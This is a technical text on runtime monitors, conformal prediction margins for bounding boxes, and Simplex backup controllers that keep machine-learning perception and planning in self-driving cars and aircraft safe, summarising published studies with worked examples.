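A classifier with a monitor can also decline to answer. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) tested many combinations of classifier and monitor. Some used an input checker (a separate learned model that looks for suspicious inputs), some used a confidence threshold of 0.8, and some used both. The next table shows four results on a dataset of network traffic, in which the classifier had to recognise cyberattacks. Some types of attack appeared only in the test data.

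| Classifier and monitor | Errors without monitor | Errors remaining | Outputs rejected | Share of rejected outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with input checker | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44% |
| Naive Bayes with the same input checker | 26.9% | 25.3% | 22.2% | 7% |
| Random forest with confidence threshold | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Logistic regression with confidence threshold | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 37% |

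The input checker rejected the same share of inputs for the first two classifiers. It caught 79% of the errors of the random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only 6% of the errors of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. Rejecting the same share of inputs at random would have caught 22% of naive Bayes's errors. Most of those errors were evidently on inputs that the checker classified as normal.

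The confidence threshold had no useful effect on the random forest, which was nearly always more than 80% confident, even when it was wrong. With logistic regression, the threshold removed most of the errors but also rejected about half of the correct outputs. Khokhar and colleagues conclude that engineers have to set the threshold separately for each classifier.

The best results came from a dataset of air and oil leaks in a metro control system. The random forest was wrong on 12.6% of the test data, and the input checker removed 99.8% of these errors with hardly any false alarms. Khokhar and colleagues had left the oil leaks out of the training data, and these unfamiliar inputs made up about 12% of the test data. Almost all the errors were therefore probably oil leaks that looked different from everything in training. A detector of unusual inputs works very well in such a case, but engineers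 cannot count on all errors being like this.

On photographs, the monitors again caught many errors but also rejected many correct outputs. In one test on facial expressions, the best combination rejected almost 90% of the wrong outputs. On pictures of flowers, only 30 to 40% of the outputs that the stricter monitors rejected were wrong. The classifiers were older networks working on small images, so current models would have different error rates. Engineers would still have to find out how many correct outputs a monitor rejects.

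In an arrangement called a recovery block, another classifier takes over if the monitor rejects the first one's output, and the system triggers the fallback only if it has rejected every classifier's output. In Khokhar and colleagues' tests, a recovery block gave about as many correct answers as the random forest alone and turned many errors into rejections, although a vote among monitored classifiers left fewer errors. Running the extra classifiers may take too long when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

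A monitor's response can also be gradual. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor for a road-sign classifier. They measure the classifier's accuracy on images with different levels of artificial blur and haze, then train the monitor on these images to recognise three ranges of accuracy. If the expected accuracy is above 70%, the car drives normally. If it is between 40% and 70%, the car limits its speed, and if it is below 40%, the car hands over control or stops. The monitor estimates how reliable the classifier is in the current conditions, not whether its latest output is wrong. Like the other input monitors, it does not process the model's output. Driving slowly is a much milder fallback than an emergency stop, so more false alarms are tolerable.

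### From wrong estimates to a runaway turn

Rejecting an error only matters if the error would have led to a failure. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines how errors lead to failures in TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading, and a controller steers accordingly. The system fails if the aircraft gets more than eight metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

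They first ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true position and heading. These frequencies replaced the camera and the network in a simplified model of the aircraft and its controller. A program could then calculate the probability of failure over a given number of steering decisions.

The monitor uses rules about the values of certain features in the network's last layers. These rules were learned from other images on which the estimates had been badly wrong. If an image matches one of these rules, the system discards the estimate and takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

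The monitor rejected 17.9% of the images. Among the rest, the network's choice between left, straight and right was wrong 24% of the time, down from 30% without the monitor. For an aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight, the published frequencies give a 0.98% chance of exceeding the heading limit within two steering decisions without the monitor, and 0.43% with it. The monitor therefore reduced the error rate by a fifth and this probability of failure by more than half.

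The reason is that nearly all of this risk comes from one type of error. If the aircraft is already heading right and the network estimates "left", the controller steers it further right. The monitor caught 34% of all heading errors but 64% of these. Its average coverage therefore understates its benefit, while the same measure would overstate the benefit of a monitor that mostly caught harmless errors. Engineers can't tell from images alone whether the average is too low or too high a measure of the benefit, because that depends on how the controller responds.

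The analysis assumes that the images in operation have the same distribution as the test images, as Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that each new image passes or fails the check independently of the previous ones, which makes the probability of ten rejections in a row about 3 in 100 million. But images taken moments apart look much alike. If 90% of rejections were followed by another, the system would reach ten in a row and abort in about 7% of cases. Errors that pass the monitor may persist in the same way, which would make the true probability of failure higher than calculated.

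*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids these assumptions by considering the worst case, in which TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. This kind of analysis can identify which estimates are dangerous without data on how often they occur, but it doesn't provide a probability of failure.

### Deliberate attacks

Someone may also deliberately alter an image so that the model gets it wrong, and changes that a person would barely notice can be enough. Many researchers have proposed detectors for such images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting these images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection seems easier.

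Suppose a system classifies an original image correctly, and for every change up to size ε it either still gives the right answer or rejects the image. From this system we can build a classifier that never rejects and is right for every change up to ε/2:

1. Run the system on the altered image. If it accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for any that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.

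The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the system accepts it, the system's answer is right. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier which withstands changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands changes up to ε. The option to reject images therefore at most doubles the size of the changes a system can handle, if computing time doesn't matter.

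Tramèr used this theorem to check whether the claims made for 14 published detectors were plausible, and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was said to handle 75% of images under changes up to a size of 2.9, which implies a classifier that is right on 75% under changes up to 1.45. The best existing classifier was right on 30%. The claims were implausible mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attackers who adapt to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors. For two methods with mathematically guaranteed results, the figures matched the theorem well. The detector achieved 37%, and the classifier achieved 39% at half the size of change.

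The theorem does not rule out a practical detector that works better than any practical classifier, because the search in step 2 would take far too long for real images. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, since the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by a lack of data and not of computing power. The proof also assumes that the combined size of two successive changes is never larger than the sum of their sizes, which does not hold for the usual measure of a sticker or patch that covers part of an image. The theorem concerns the worst possible change to an image, so it doesn't limit how well a monitor can detect ordinary errors, such as those at dusk.

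*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) says earlier evidence was mixed on whether rejection helps against attacks, and combines rejection with a method that also learns from the images to be classified. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) objects that Tramèr's measure doesn't penalize a system for rejecting an image after even the tiniest change, and proposes counting such rejections as losses. This is clearly right for a car, because an attacker who can't make the detector miss a pedestrian may still be able to make the car brake on an empty motorway.

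## Can a correction to the output be proved to work?

When a monitor rejects an output, the car has to operate without it. If the model has detected a pedestrian but drawn the bounding box badly, a post-processing stage can instead keep the detection and enlarge the box. Researchers have proved that this works, but only under conditions that engineers must show hold for their own detector.

### How large the box has to be

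The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, point out that a higher IoU is not always safer. A box that covers only the left 60% of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.6, but the car may treat the other 40% as free road. A box that contains the whole pedestrian but is twice as wide and twice as high has an IoU of only 0.25. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole of the true box, which a human labeller drew.

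Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved how the two ideas are connected. If the IoU of the predicted and the true box is always at least t, the predicted box will contain the true one after a post-processing stage multiplies its width and height by

k = (2 − t)/t

The proof has four steps:

1. The two boxes together cover at least the area of the true box, so the area they share is at least a fraction t of the true box.
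2. This shared area is a rectangle inside the true box. It cannot be higher than the true box, so it must be at least t times as wide (and, by the same reasoning, at least t times as high).
3. In the worst case, the shared rectangle lies against one edge of the true box, and all of the missing width is on the other side. Measured in widths of the true box, half the rectangle's width is t/2, and it has to grow to t/2 + (1 − t) to reach the far edge. The ratio of these two numbers is k.
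4. The predicted box contains the shared rectangle, so enlarging the predicted box by the same factor covers at least as much.

Suppose t is 0.5, the true box is 40 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the right height but covers only the left 20 pixels. The predicted box's centre is 30 pixels from the true box's right edge, so it has to extend 30 pixels to each side to reach that edge. This makes it 60 pixels wide, three times its original width. A smaller factor would not cover the true box, so the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions.

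A factor of 3 in both directions makes the box nine times as large, and the stage has to enlarge every box because it cannot detect which ones are wrong. If a pedestrian 60 cm wide stands on the pavement, half a metre from the car's path, the enlarged box reaches 10 cm into the path. Braking for this would be a false alarm caused entirely by the correction. With an IoU of at least 0.8, the factor is only 1.5, and the same pedestrian's box would stay well clear of the path.

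### The planner's buffer and the measured errors

The motion planner, which chooses the car's path, usually keeps a fixed distance from every box. Schuster and colleagues show that this buffer allows a smaller enlargement. If the buffer is X on each side and the object is at most W wide, the width factor falls from k to k − 2X/W, but never below 1.

They calculate this for cars. The largest car German law allows is 2.5 metres wide and 7 metres long, and it looks widest when its 7.43-metre diagonal lies across the view. A 50 cm buffer then reduces the factor only from 3 to 2.87. The buffer helps much more with narrow objects. If no pedestrian is more than a metre wide, it reduces the factor from 3 to 2.

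Schuster and colleagues also measured how much a real detector's boxes needed to be enlarged. They trained a small detector on 738 images from a driving simulator and compared the boxes it predicted for cars with the true boxes in the same images.

| Minimum IoU | Proved factor | Largest measured factor | Average measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 4.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
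| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

On average, the boxes needed to be only about 8% wider, so most of the proved enlargement is usually unnecessary. A smaller factor, such as the average plus six standard deviations (1.78 for an IoU of at least 0.5), would not cover every box. The worst car in the data needed 2.26, about ten standard deviations above the average. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, six standard deviations guarantee only that fewer than 2.8% of boxes need more. The measured factors are also probably too low for new images, because detectors usually place boxes more accurately on images they were trained on.

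The theorem covers every box that meets its condition, in any weather, but it provides no evidence that the condition holds. Engineers have to test the detector to find out whether the IoU is always at least 0.5. If the model draws no box, the IoU is 0 and no factor is large enough. Schuster and colleagues leave such misses to future work.

### Boxes lost before the correction

The enlargement also fails if an earlier stage has discarded the right box. Detectors usually produce many overlapping boxes for one object. A standard stage called non-max suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence score and removes all others that overlap strongly with it. But the score does not measure how completely a box covers the object, so the stage may discard a box that contains the whole pedestrian and scores 0.89, and keep one that cuts off an arm and scores 0.90.

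Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, proposes non-max inclusion instead:

1. Discard all boxes with scores below the detection threshold and sort the rest by score.
2. Take the box with the highest score and group it with all boxes that overlap strongly with it.
3. Output one box that contains the whole group.
4. Repeat with the remaining boxes until none are left.

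Every box above the threshold ends up inside some output box, so if one of those boxes covers the object, the output does too. Cheng combines this with a training method that accepts small deviations from the true box, and proves how much enlargement is enough to make up for them. The final output is then certain to contain the vehicle in every training image where the deviations stay within the tolerance, but the proof does not extend to new images.

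Cheng tried non-max inclusion with a laser-based detector that could produce 20 boxes for a single vehicle. In this unoptimised prototype, the combined box could be up to 60% wider and 30% longer than the highest-scoring one. At that width, the box for a 1.8-metre-wide car would be 2.9 metres wide, which is most of a lane. Cheng therefore uses the method only in a critical area near the car, and regards false detections there as a matter of performance rather than safety, except in driver-assistance systems, where unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. That exception seems too narrow, since the driver behind is at risk even if the car in front drives itself.

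### What a theorem prover found missing

Even a correct theorem about boxes is only one part of the argument that a car is safe. Cheng and colleagues tested such an argument by translating it into formal logic and checking it with PVS, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises. Their post-processing stage made every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, the largest factors needed in an illustrative set of training images. The argument had two premises:

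- The training data faithfully represents the operational design domain.
- On the training images, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

The conclusion that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians throughout the operational design domain did not follow from the stated premises, although it looks convincing. One missing premise was that the labelled boxes really contain the pedestrians. If a labeller leaves out an outstretched arm, an enlarged box can cover the label without covering the whole person. The other was the mathematical rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Adding both premises made it possible to prove the conclusion.

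The rule is trivial, but engineers have to provide evidence for the premise about labels. Even rare labelling errors mattered in the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues.

The gap also affects calculations of confidence. Some engineers assign a degree of belief to each piece of evidence and combine these using Dempster–Shafer theory, a set of rules for merging uncertain evidence. If they are certain of the two original premises, the rules give complete certainty in the conclusion, even though it does not follow from those premises. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is only an upper limit on the confidence that is justified. If the engineers are only 90% sure that the labels are right, the argument can support at most 90% confidence in its conclusion, however strong the other evidence is.

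The first premise is an even bigger problem. To keep the proof simple, Cheng and colleagues assumed that whatever is true of all training images is also true of all images in operation. Taken literally, this can hold only if the car never encounters an image outside the training data, because being a training image is itself true of all training images. The second premise also requires the model to have drawn a box for every labelled pedestrian. The study therefore proves that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't prove that the premises are true of any car.

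### Margins set from held-out data

Conformal prediction replaces the unrealistic premise with a statistical one. It takes its margin from calibration data, which are labelled examples that the developers have kept out of training. In its simplest form for bounding boxes, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match its boxes to the true ones.
2. For each matched box, find the smallest margin in pixels that, added to all four sides, would make it contain the true box.
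3. Sort these n margins from smallest to largest and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − e), rounded up, where e is the permitted error rate.
4. In operation, add this margin to every box.

With 999 calibration pedestrians and a permitted error rate of 1%, the stage uses the 990th smallest margin, say 14 pixels. If the next pedestrian the model detects is statistically no different from those 999, the margin that pedestrian needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The 14-pixel correction is too small only if that margin is one of the ten largest, which has a probability of 1%.

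This argument makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of its errors, so conformal prediction works with any detector. It does require the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. Guaranteeing an error rate of e also takes at least 1/e − 1 calibration examples, which is 99 for a rate of 1% and almost ten million for a rate of one in ten million. With the minimum number, the margin is the largest one that any example needed.

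Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to railway signals. They took 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines, leaving at least five seconds between images so that the same signal would not appear again and again. The permitted error rate was 10%. They calculated one margin that covers detected signals only, and another that controls the average share of all signals in an image that remain uncovered. The table shows how many times as wide and high the boxes became on average. (This is the square root of the growth in area.)

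| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals in the image |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | Impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, trained further on railway images | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, trained further on railway images | 1.61 | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins for detected signals but did worst across all signals. It drew few boxes, but they were accurate. A detector can therefore score well in the first column by reporting only the easy signals.

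### The pedestrian without a box

The two impossible cases have the same problem as the example of the man in the dark coat. If a detector draws no box in an image that contains a signal, the signal stays uncovered however large the margin is. When this happens in too many images, no margin can bring the error rate down to 10%.

The factor of 13 arose for a related reason. When all signals counted, a box that belonged to another object could also cover a signal, so the calculation enlarged every box until enough of the undetected signals were inside one. The test results met the 10% target, but a box 13 times too wide and too high is no use for finding a signal and, in the running example, would make the car stop for almost anything.

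A better way to recover missed objects is to lower the confidence threshold, since the model may have produced a box for the man in the dark coat with a score of 0.1. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates this threshold first and then the margins, and proves a guarantee for the combination. In one test on everyday photographs, the target of at least as many boxes as real objects in 98% of the images required an average of 26 boxes per image. The criterion counts boxes but ignores their location, so a false detection can make up for a missed person. The method does not limit false detections, and attempts to add such a limit generally failed.

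The guarantee also requires the detector to produce at least one box in every image. Even when it holds, it can be worthless in practice. With the best settings, the boxes had to grow by only 6% to cover 95% of the objects' area on average. With an unsuitable rule for matching boxes to objects, the method met the same statistical target, but the boxes became 29 times as wide and high.

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians and conformal margins cover 99% of those it finds. Then up to 2% of pedestrians are missed or only partly covered, and even perfect margins would still leave 1% missed.

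Enlarging the box is therefore most useful when a detector rarely misses its object but often misplaces the box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing system that detects the runway, cuts it out of the image, and uses its corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The position becomes unreliable if the cut-out contains fewer than three corners, so adding a margin around the box directly prevents a failure. An excessive margin makes the corners harder to locate, and the paper proposes a score that penalises margins that are too small or too large. *TriCCOT* (2026), a system for recognising objects in space, calibrates each side of the box separately. This also corrects a detector that consistently draws its boxes too far to one side, an error that averaging over successive frames cannot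 remove.

### When conditions change

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which driving often violates. Suppose that 90% of the calibration pedestrians appear by day and 10% at dusk, and that the margin covers 99.9% of them by day and 90.9% at dusk. Average coverage is then 99%, the guaranteed level. If half of the pedestrians the car later detects appear at dusk, average coverage falls to 95.4%, and the share of detected pedestrians whose boxes are too small rises from 1% to 4.6%.

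Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested margins on three sets of driving images. They allowed a 10% error rate for each side of a box. Errors on the four sides may add up to 40%, so full coverage is guaranteed for only 60% of boxes. In the tests, between 69% and 75% of boxes were fully covered. For one of the three sets, they used a detector trained on different images, and the guarantee still held. This is reassuring about using a detector on unfamiliar images, which conformal prediction allows. It doesn't show whether the guarantee holds when conditions change after calibration, because the calibration images came from the same set as the test images. Ries and colleagues acknowledge that new weather, lighting or sensors may invalidate the guarantee.

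They also compared a fixed margin with one that grows when the model estimates that a box is uncertain. On one set, the variable margin raised the average IoU from 75% to 80%, while the share of boxes covered fell from 75% to 72%. Some of the improvement may come from covering fewer boxes, but a separate score that penalises uncovered sides also improved. A variable margin uses road space better, but it depends on the model estimating high uncertainty where its boxes are inaccurate.

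Successive video frames are not exchangeable either, because 30 frames of one pedestrian are much more alike than 30 frames of different people. Engineers who calibrate on single frames may get a margin that is large enough in 99% of frames but too small throughout an entire crossing. Treating each crossing as one example avoids this but leaves far fewer examples.

### An average is not a promise about one pedestrian

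Andéol, Mossina and colleagues stress that the conformal guarantee is an average over both new images and possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration examples and a permitted error rate of 1%, there is about a 7% chance that the calibration set is easy enough to leave the finished system with an actual error rate above 1.5%.

Other methods limit this risk directly. In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) studied a network that predicts which of 17 typical manoeuvres another vehicle might make in the next three seconds. They lowered its thresholds until it recognised the actual manoeuvre as possible in all 63,786 examples of a held-out data set. This guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that the network would rule out the actual manoeuvre at most 0.039% of the time. On separate data, it did so 0.016% of the time.

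This is a very low rate for a proved limit, and the measured rate was within it. But the proof requires independent examples, and all the data came from traffic on one American highway. Halving the limit also takes about twice as much data, so guaranteeing at most one error in ten million would take hundreds of millions of examples. Chen and colleagues consider their rate too high for real self-driving cars, though they note that a wrong prediction does not necessarily cause a crash and that the link between the two needs further research. Andéol, Fel and colleagues likewise doubt that conformal prediction alone can achieve low enough risks for railways.

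A 99% guarantee averaged over all detected pedestrians allows 91% at dusk, however much data is used. A guarantee for each individual image would be much more useful, but it is mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for day and dusk, which gives each group its own 99% guarantee and makes the boxes at dusk larger. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per group for stable margins, and some of their groups had fewer. Engineers also have to choose the groups in advance. If they don't create a separate group for people in dark coats, those people share a margin at dusk with everyone in light clothing, and the error rate for them can be far above 1%.

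## Can a simple backup controller keep an untrusted model safe?

A backup controller lets the model make any error the system can still recover from, and takes over shortly before recovery would become impossible. The stages described so far instead look for errors in the model's output or account for them.

### Simple programs that protect complex ones

The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced this design as the Simplex architecture. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They run the fast one, allow it only to rearrange the items in the list, and check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct, however bad the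 fast program is.

This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. But nobody can tell from a driving command alone whether it is the right one, so Simplex checks whether the backup could still prevent an accident after the car has carried out the command.

The architecture combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple one, and a switch that selects which one is in control. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms the switch relies on. A state is admissible if it violates no safety requirement at that moment, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is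 admissible, but it is no longer recoverable.

Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The safety proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is an advantage over monitors that check single outputs, because developers have to measure those monitors' coverage again whenever they retrain the model.

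### A car approaching a pedestrian

For a car driving straight towards a pedestrian who stands still, the recoverable states are easy to calculate. If the car's speed is v, its brakes take a time t to respond and then slow it at a rate b, it can stop within the distance d if

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

The first term is the reaction distance and the second the braking distance. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car needs the following distances:

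| Speed | Dry road (b = 8 m/s²) | Wet road (b = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 11 m |
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 28 m |
| 80 km/h | 38 m | 68 m |
| 130 km/h | 92 m | 174 m |

The switch must act before the distance shrinks to this limit, because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose the switch checks every tenth of a second, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road and needs 16.2 metres to stop. If the car holds its speed, it covers another 1.4 metres before the next check, so it must now be at least 17.6 metres from the pedestrian. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², it must be at least 18.2 metres away, because it will also be going faster by the next check.

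At a distance of 18 metres, the switch can therefore accept a command to hold the speed but must reject one to accelerate. Hobbs and colleagues describe this procedure, in which the switch predicts the next state and passes on the command only if that state is recoverable. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a common alternative is to allow for the fastest possible change in one time step. If the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², this switch hands control to the backup below 18.2 metres, whatever the command. This method is simpler, but the car brakes slightly earlier than necessary.

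The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If it returns control as soon as the state is recoverable again, the car may alternate between accelerating and emergency braking. Engineers can prevent this, for example, by leaving the backup in control until the car has stopped.

### Changing the command as little as possible

At 18 metres, the switch makes the car brake as hard as it can because the complex controller commanded it to accelerate, although not accelerating would have been enough for the next tenth of a second. A safety filter avoids such unnecessarily strong interventions by choosing the safe command closest to the complex controller's.

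To keep the formula short, assume that the brakes respond immediately. The car's reserve is then the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car accelerates at a rate a (negative when it brakes), the reserve changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). The filter allows the reserve to shrink by at most αh per second, where α is a number that the engineers choose. The smaller the reserve is, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero. Solving for a gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

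a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

For a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, with α equal to 1 per second, the filter stops allowing acceleration when the pedestrian is 26 metres away. If the car were still going at 50 km/h at 19 metres, it would have to brake at 4 m/s², and at 12 metres at the full 8 m/s². If the complex controller is already braking harder than the filter requires, the filter does not change its command. Doubling α delays the first intervention from 26 to 19 metres but makes the braking more abrupt.

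A filter that controls steering as well as speed has to solve a small optimisation problem at every time step. Hobbs and colleagues compared filters with switches in a simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle. The filters intervened more gradually but were more cautious, keeping the vehicle slightly further from the limit.

### What the proofs assume

In the formula for the whole system's failure probability, a working Simplex design counts as having perfect coverage of the complex controller's errors and a fallback that never fails. This is far better than any monitor did in the tests described earlier, but it depends on several assumptions.

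The equations must describe the real car. If the switch assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car starts braking 16.2 metres before the pedestrian and hits them at 35 km/h. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but then the car would start braking at 28 metres even on a dry road, often for people the complex controller would have avoided by itself. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes knowledge of the recoverable states as what limits how well the switching can work.

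The switch also needs accurate measurements of the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. If the measured distance is two metres too long, the car brakes two metres too late and hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h. Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the largest possible error from the measured distance, but only if they know how large that error can be.

A backup controller can guarantee safety only if a safe action always exists and the system starts in a recoverable state. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car is already in an unrecoverable state, and switching to the backup controller cannot change that. To guarantee safety, the car would have had to pass the van at no more than 38 km/h in case someone was behind it.

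Engineers may not have to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the backup only has to propose manoeuvres that end in a safe state, and a monitor checks each proposal. If the backup fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system carries out the last one that passed the check. The backup can therefore be a neural network. In a case study by Mehmood and colleagues, the system provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, although its neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The monitor still needs correct equations for the system and accurate information about its state.

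Finally, the backup can protect the system only if both it and the switch keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the switch or the simple controller, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha asks engineers to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always runs on time.

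### When the distance comes from a learned model

The braking formula needs the distance to the pedestrian. If the switch gets this distance from the camera model and the model misses the pedestrian, the switch calculates as if the road were empty and accepts every command. The car then hits the pedestrian at full speed, even though all the equations are correct.

Suppose the camera model misses the pedestrian in 1% of encounters. In another 1%, it detects the pedestrian, but the planning software drives on anyway. A Simplex design that uses the same camera model prevents all the accidents caused by the planning software but none of those caused by missed detections. It reduces the failure probability from 2% to 1%, and a better backup controller could not reduce it further.

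Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, see this as a general problem. Every system that interacts with its surroundings needs a representation of them to calculate what to do. In a self-driving car, learned perception builds this representation, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot assure its accuracy. The proof that the backup controller is safe therefore holds only if perception, the least trusted part of the car, is accurate.

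### Synergistic Simplex

One remedy is to give the switch its own perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which adds a safety layer that detects obstacles from the geometry of laser measurements, without machine learning. The safety layer only determines whether an object is there, without classifying it. If the learned system has missed a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

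The laser detector is mathematically guaranteed to find every obstacle whose height is at least a fixed minimum plus a certain multiple of its distance. Suppose the required height is 30 cm plus 2 cm for every metre of distance. The detector is then certain to find a child one metre tall within 35 metres. With the braking values used above, a car on a dry road could stop in that distance from 77 km/h, so this would be its highest safe speed. The guarantee would not cover a person lying on the road, 30 cm high, at any distance.

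Perception Simplex brakes too often because it has no information about which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the lane boundaries detected by the learned system. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. When the safety layer rejects a command, it can also send the obstacle's position to the learned planner and request a new command. It brakes only if the new command is also unsafe.

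Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use learned outputs only from functions that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. They exclude a shared preprocessing step, for example, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer.

They then compare the probability that a fault leads to unsafe driving. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault directly causes unsafe driving, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault corrupts the safety layer.

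| What is faulty | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Only lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The zeros follow from assumptions, including that the laser detector never fails within its verified limits. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk in the last row marginal, but its size depends on f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of unsafe driving when both functions are faulty is 0.82 for the learned system alone, 0.10 for Perception Simplex and 0.46 for Synergistic Simplex.

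How often both functions are faulty at once also matters. If each is faulty on 1% of occasions and the faults are statistically independent, both are faulty on one occasion in 10,000. With the same values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, using the lane boundaries adds 36 unsafe events per million occasions in that case, and 1,800 if half the faults coincide. Bansal and colleagues require only that neither function's output feeds into the other. In their test system, a single learned driving program, TransFuser++, performs both functions using the same camera and laser data, so darkness or a dirty lens could easily impair both.

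They tested the designs in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each of three systems in two situations. To imitate the learned system missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed past an obstacle in the next lane | Average time of completed routes |
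|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops. The earlier design made nine unnecessary stops in ten runs, which shows that a proved safety layer can have a high false-alarm rate. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither design completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a test in another simulator, nuPlan, the planner could use the obstacle's position to change lanes early enough, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

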